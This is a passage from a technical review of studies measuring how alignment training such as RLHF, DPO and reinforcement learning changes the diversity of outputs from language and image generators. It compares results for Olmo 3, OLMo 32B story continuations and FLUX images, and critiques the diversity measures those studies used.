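Each group has a clear preference, but the two conflict, so the combined figure suggests that people hardly care. Alpha would also be low, which a researcher might wrongly blame on careless raters. A developer who relied on the average would give the teachers a set that most of them did not want. Researchers should choose the groups before collecting the ratings, based on who will use the outputs, and report each group's result with its margin of error.

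## What the measures show about models after alignment training

Most comparisons of a generator before and after alignment training show a loss of diversity, but the size of the loss varies, and some show an increase. Much of this variation arises because researchers measured different things.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) is an early comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. As Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka summarise it in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), RLHF made models generalise better than supervised fine-tuning alone did, but it also made their outputs less diverse. Diversity fell less across different prompts than among outputs for the same prompt.

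A smaller loss of diversity across prompts is unsurprising, because differences between the prompts add some of the variation. Summaries of ten different news articles will differ even if the model always writes the same summary of any one article.

### More varied words, less varied content

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, found that diversity can rise and fall at the same time. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, using one story for each prompt, so they measured diversity across prompts. They scored three aspects of the stories:

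- **Words:** distinct-n, averaged over runs of one, two and three words, in samples of equal size.
- **Grammar:** the average distance between diagrams of the sentences' grammatical structure.
- **Content:** the average distance between the sentences' embeddings.

The instruction-tuned versions generally used more varied words than the base versions, but their grammar and content were less varied, with a larger drop in grammar than in content.

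Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that preference tuning also made the wording less varied. They compared preference-tuned models with supervised fine-tuned models rather than base models, but this probably doesn't explain the conflict. When Guo and colleagues followed one model, OLMo, through its training, supervised fine-tuning changed little, and the DPO stage after it still made the wording more varied. Guo and colleagues suggest that the choice of task explains the difference.

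Results from Karouzos and colleagues support this explanation. They studied Olmo 3, a later model family, and measured how much the wording varied among outputs for the same prompt, using EAD, the version of distinct-n that adjusts for length. Between fine-tuning and the end of training, the score of one line of models rose from 0.72 to 0.79 on stories but fell from 0.58 to 0.48 on one set of news summaries. Since the models and the measure were the same, the direction of the change depended on the task.

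Sumita and colleagues also found that wording and content can change separately. For Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, they built hybrids with the aligned model's lower layers and the base model's higher layers. As the share of aligned layers grew, the distance between embeddings generally moved from the base model's level towards the aligned model's. But some hybrids had more varied wording than either original model. Every model received plain text without a chat template, so the template cannot explain these differences.

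### Olmo 3 through its training stages

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters, all descended from the same base model. The versions belong to three lines:

- **Think** learned from worked reasoning by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** started from the fine-tuned Think model. It then had its own fine-tuning, on direct answers from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
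- **RL-Zero** is a group of six models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested questions. The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6, with about 500 prompts for most tasks, and removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring the answers. Their main measure was the average distance between embeddings. The changes below are percentages of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks:

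| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost the most diversity at fine-tuning. The Instruct row compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, but Instruct started from a Think model with only 38% of the base diversity left. Instruct's own fine-tuning raised this to 62%, and DPO then removed 23 points, most of the gain. DPO removed only 4 points in the Think line, probably because the Think model had little diversity left to lose.

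Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the model lines to the training data and advise developers who value diversity to train on answers from several models. The advice is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of sources. The two sets of fine-tuning data also differed in format and content, and the Instruct model had already been through the Think stage.

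The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their diversity but improved much less. On school mathematics, their first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language-model judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's. Their high diversity may therefore partly reflect how little the training changed them.

Every model ran at a temperature of 0.6, but the base model's developers recommend 1. The lower temperature reduced the base model's score by 11%, so the losses would have looked slightly larger if the base model had run at 1.

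The four measures disagreed most about stories:

| Measure on stories | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.202 |
| Vendi Score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Contradiction score | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The first two measures use the same embeddings, so their agreement is not independent evidence. EAD more than tripled, but it pools the words of all 16 stories, so repetition within one story lowers it as much as repetition between stories. Base models often repeat themselves within a story. If this one did, alignment training could have raised EAD by reducing that repetition, without making the stories differ more from one another.

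The contradiction score comes from a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It is 0 when the outputs imply one another, 1 when they are unrelated and higher when they contradict one another. The program pairs sentences by position, comparing the first sentence of one output with the first sentence of another, and so on. Sentences paired this way will often be unrelated even if the stories share a plot, so scores near 1 are weak evidence that the plots differ.

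The same judge preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's about 97% of the time. Nobody rated the diversity of these outputs, so the study cannot show how much of the 63% fall in embedding distance a reader would notice.

### Does removing the reasoning restore diversity?

The Think models reason before they answer, which might itself make their answers less diverse. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning. They conclude that diversity did not recover on any task, which would mean that training had built the loss of diversity into the models.

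Their own results are less uniform. On mathematics, stories and contested questions, the scores stayed far below the base model's. But on summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Its score also roughly doubled on the two sets of news summaries.

Skipping the reasoning made the Reddit summaries more varied but much worse, so the extra variation may have been unwelcome. A judge preferred them to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, compared with 38% for summaries written with reasoning.

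### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes will usually become less diverse, because answers can be wrong in many ways. For the six of the 15 tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss of diversity from any loss among the correct answers. They measured the average distance among all outputs, then among the correct outputs alone. If the second distance also falls, the correct answers have become more alike.

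For one set of short Python problems, MBPP, the distance among all outputs fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.069 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.222. Among correct programs it fell from 0.196 to 0.058, a drop of 0.138. The second drop is 62% of the first, so about 62% of the loss remains after removing the errors. The same calculation for all six tasks gives:

| Task | Fall among all outputs | Fall among correct outputs | Share that remains |
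|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.089 | 0.062 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% |
| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for instructions and mathematics (83% and 57% to 64%). It gives 38% for MBPP, which seems to be the share due to removed errors, because the scores in the paper's table work out to 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think.

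The low figure for HumanEval should also be interpreted cautiously. The base model found a correct program for only about 23 of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its score for correct programs covers only those problems, which were probably easy ones with little room for variety. The Instruct model's score covers nearly all 164. A fairer test would use only problems that both models solved several times.

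Even when diversity falls among correct answers, the model may not be using fewer methods. The test used a general text encoder, so two mathematical solutions that use the same method in different words could be further apart than two that use different methods in similar words. For programs, the researchers also compared the structure of the code. The average structural distance among correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think, which is better evidence that the solutions themselves became more alike.

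In practice, this reduces the benefit of drawing many answers and taking the most common one. On school mathematics, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison of equally accurate models is more informative. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

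Shypula and colleagues counted only outputs of acceptable quality and found higher diversity in preference-tuned models than in base models. Tuning removes both errors and acceptable alternatives, and the balance between these effects also helps explain their result.

### Several views in one longer answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett offered a different reply in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025). They argue that an aligned model may put several views into one longer answer, so that similar answers need not mean lost content. Suppose ten people ask whether to rent or buy a home:

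| Model | Ten answers | Views in each answer | Views in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Five argue for renting, five for buying | 1 | 2 |
| Aligned, combining views | All ten explain both sides | 2 | 2 |
| Aligned, losing a view | All ten argue for buying | 1 | 1 |

In this invented example, the distance between embeddings would be close to zero for both aligned models, although only one of them has dropped a view. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to list the views in each answer and count how many different views appear across the set.

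Karouzos and colleagues did not make this count, and they acknowledge that their measures cannot show which perspectives a model has lost. On the contested questions in the PRISM collection, both final models kept only 22% of the base model's embedding distance. Instruct's contradiction score fell from 1.09 to 0.95, which the researchers interpret as its answers converging on one stance. But answers that each set out the same two sides would also contradict one another less, so the result fits the reply equally well.

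The reply is much weaker for other tasks. A story usually has one plot, and someone who asks for a random number wants one number. An aligned model cannot make up for a narrow range of plots by putting ten of them into one story, so the loss of diversity in stories needs another explanation. The reply remains plausible for advice and contested questions, where a low embedding distance alone is poor evidence that views have disappeared.

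### Variation inside a story

Stories can also become flatter from beginning to end, which comparisons between whole outputs may miss. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model and the models after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each version the opening 40% to 90% of a published story, asked it to continue, and compared the continuation with the author's own. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), a set of writing workshops (230) and a public website (100).

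The theme measure takes the distances between the embeddings of consecutive sentences and divides their standard deviation by their average. Distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73, which gives 0.87, while four distances of 2 give 0. A high score means that the text stays on a subject and then jumps. For *New Yorker* stories, the score was 0.105 for the human authors, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after fine-tuning and about 0.08 after DPO and reinforcement learning. The final model's distances were slightly larger on average than the human authors', but more even.

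A classifier also labelled the main emotion of each sentence:

| Sentences in *New Yorker* continuations | Authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

By these figures, the final model was no further from the human levels overall than the base model, although Li and colleagues write that it was. The share of conflict went from 27 points above the human level in the base model to 12.5 points below it in the final model, and surprise went from 12 points above to 8 below. The share of neutral sentences was about 16 points off in both models.

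The result for style also depends on the point of comparison. The base model's style varied about six times as much across stories as the human authors' did, which is far too much when human writing is the standard. The final model's style varied 91% less than the base model's and about 48% less than the human authors'. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever of the three sources the opening came from, although the human authors' styles differed a great deal.

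Part of the change between the base model and the fine-tuned model may come from the prompt format, because the base model received only the story, while the fine-tuned model and all later stages received the same chat template with an instruction. Three people labelled 1,000 sentences to check the emotion classifier, which agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.68). No readers judged whether the continuations felt flat, and the fall in the theme score from 0.105 to 0.08 could be too small to notice.

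*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines two other patterns in stories, their emotional arc and type of opening. Both became more uniform even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. Most evidence that diversity-preserving methods work comes from measures of wording or embeddings. Ten stories could score well on both and still all open with the weather and end hopefully, so a method that preserves one kind of variation may not preserve others.

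### Differences between simulated people

Researchers who use a model in place of survey respondents need differences between individuals, which are not the same as varied outputs. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this with 150 simulated people per model, each of whom named a colour for 199 words, twice per word. They compared the difference between one person's two answers with the difference between people:

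score = average of |difference within a person − difference between people| / √2.

If each person gives nearly the same colour twice, with a difference of 10, but different people's colours differ by 40, the score is (40 − 10)/√2, or about 21. If every simulated person draws at random from the same wide range of colours, both differences are about 40 and the score is 0, because the answers vary widely but no individual has views of their own.

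Real people scored 15.8, and every model scored far lower. Preference tuning lowered the models' score by about 0.5 on average, a statistically significant drop but a tiny one compared with the human score. In a second task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third, and a statistical model estimated the probability that they held more than one concept of each. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probability by about 0.08, although it rose for one pair of Gemma models.

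The second task also shows that varied answers can mislead. Two simulated people agreed with each other no more often than two real people did, so judged by disagreement alone, the models would have seemed at least as diverse as humans. But the simulated people's disagreements did not fall into consistent groups, the way disagreements between people with different concepts would. Putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question raised the score more than describing a person's age, job and home town did, which suggests that much of the variation was noise.

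This study covers only part of alignment training. Most of its "non-aligned" models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the one true base model gave too many invalid answers to be included. The results therefore describe the effect of preference tuning on small models that are now old.

### Similarity between different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that many different aligned models give similar answers. Similarity between models is separate from how varied one model's answers are. Suppose ten models each recommend the same city every time, but no two models recommend the same one. Each model's answers never vary, yet the group offers ten cities. If all ten models instead choose evenly among the same three cities, each model's answers are more varied, but the group offers only three cities.

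Aligned models learned from much of the same text, so similarity between them does not by itself show that alignment training caused it. Comparing them with their base models could separate the two causes. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since Schaeffer and colleagues found much less convergence when they re-examined the study.

### Image generators after preference training

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, compared the image generator FLUX.1-dev with versions trained by two reinforcement learning methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Both methods trained it for 300 steps to raise its score from a reward model of human preferences. To measure the loss of diversity, the researchers built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts with four scores:

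| Score | Pictures compared | FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Different prompts | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Coverage of art styles | Different prompts | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Differences in layout | Same prompt | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Spread of brightness, contrast and saturation | Different prompts | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

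Diversity fell on every score under both methods. Only the layout score applies to someone who sends the same request several times. The other three use prompts that name the variation, such as a portrait of an elderly South Asian woman or a painting in the Rococo style, so they measure requested diversity across prompts. A generator can therefore score badly on them by failing to follow instructions. The trained versions did follow instructions less well. On a separate test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for, the score fell from 0.663 to about 0.52.

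The layout score could make a generator that counts badly look more varied than it is. A program finds the objects in two pictures, pairs them across the pictures and adds up how much each pair overlaps. It then divides the total by the number of objects in the picture that has more. Suppose a prompt asks for three boats, and one picture has all three while the other has only two, in exactly the same places as two of the boats in the first. The similarity is then 2/3, and the missing boat counts as diversity.

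The losses also depend on the reward. When the researchers added a second reward for matching the prompt, both methods produced slightly more varied faces than the original FLUX, but the other three scores still fell. Their own method, D²-Align, adjusts the reward to offset the reward model's biases, such as higher scores for glossy pictures, and it scored better than the original FLUX on all four measures. D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, which could have limited the losses, but adding its correction to the longer DanceGRPO training also brought all four scores to about the original level or better.

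To check these results, Chen and colleagues asked twenty raters to look at 80 sets of pictures and choose which of five systems best showed the requested diversity without repeating itself. For brightness and colour, raters chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. The votes support the finding that diversity fell, though not the size of the drop. But the question combined diversity with following the prompt, and the study did not test whether raters chose the sets with better scores.

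### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Change after training | Human check of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | RLHF and fine-tuning alone | Automatic scores within and across prompts | Down, by less across prompts | None |
| Guo and colleagues | Base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, on stories | Words, grammar and embeddings, across prompts | Words up, grammar and content down | None; comparison with human writing |
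| Sumita and colleagues | Base models, aligned models and hybrids | Self-BLEU and embeddings, within prompts | Content generally down; wording highest in some hybrids | None |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 at each stage, on 15 tasks | Embedding distance within prompts | Down 62% (Think), 66% (Instruct) and 7% (RL-Zero) | None |
| Karouzos and colleagues | The same models, on stories | EAD within prompts | Up from 0.23 to about 0.80 (Think and Instruct) | None |
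| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B at each stage, continuing stories | Theme, emotion and style | More even, more neutral and less varied | Emotion labels only |
| *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* | Models trained to preserve diversity | Emotional arcs and types of opening | More uniform | None mentioned in the abstract |
| Murthy and colleagues | Small models with and without preference tuning | Differences between simulated people | Slightly down, with exceptions for Gemma | None; comparison with people's own answers |
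| Chen and colleagues | FLUX before and after DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO | Faces, styles, layout and tone | Down on all four with one reward | 20 raters compared systems but did not test the scores |
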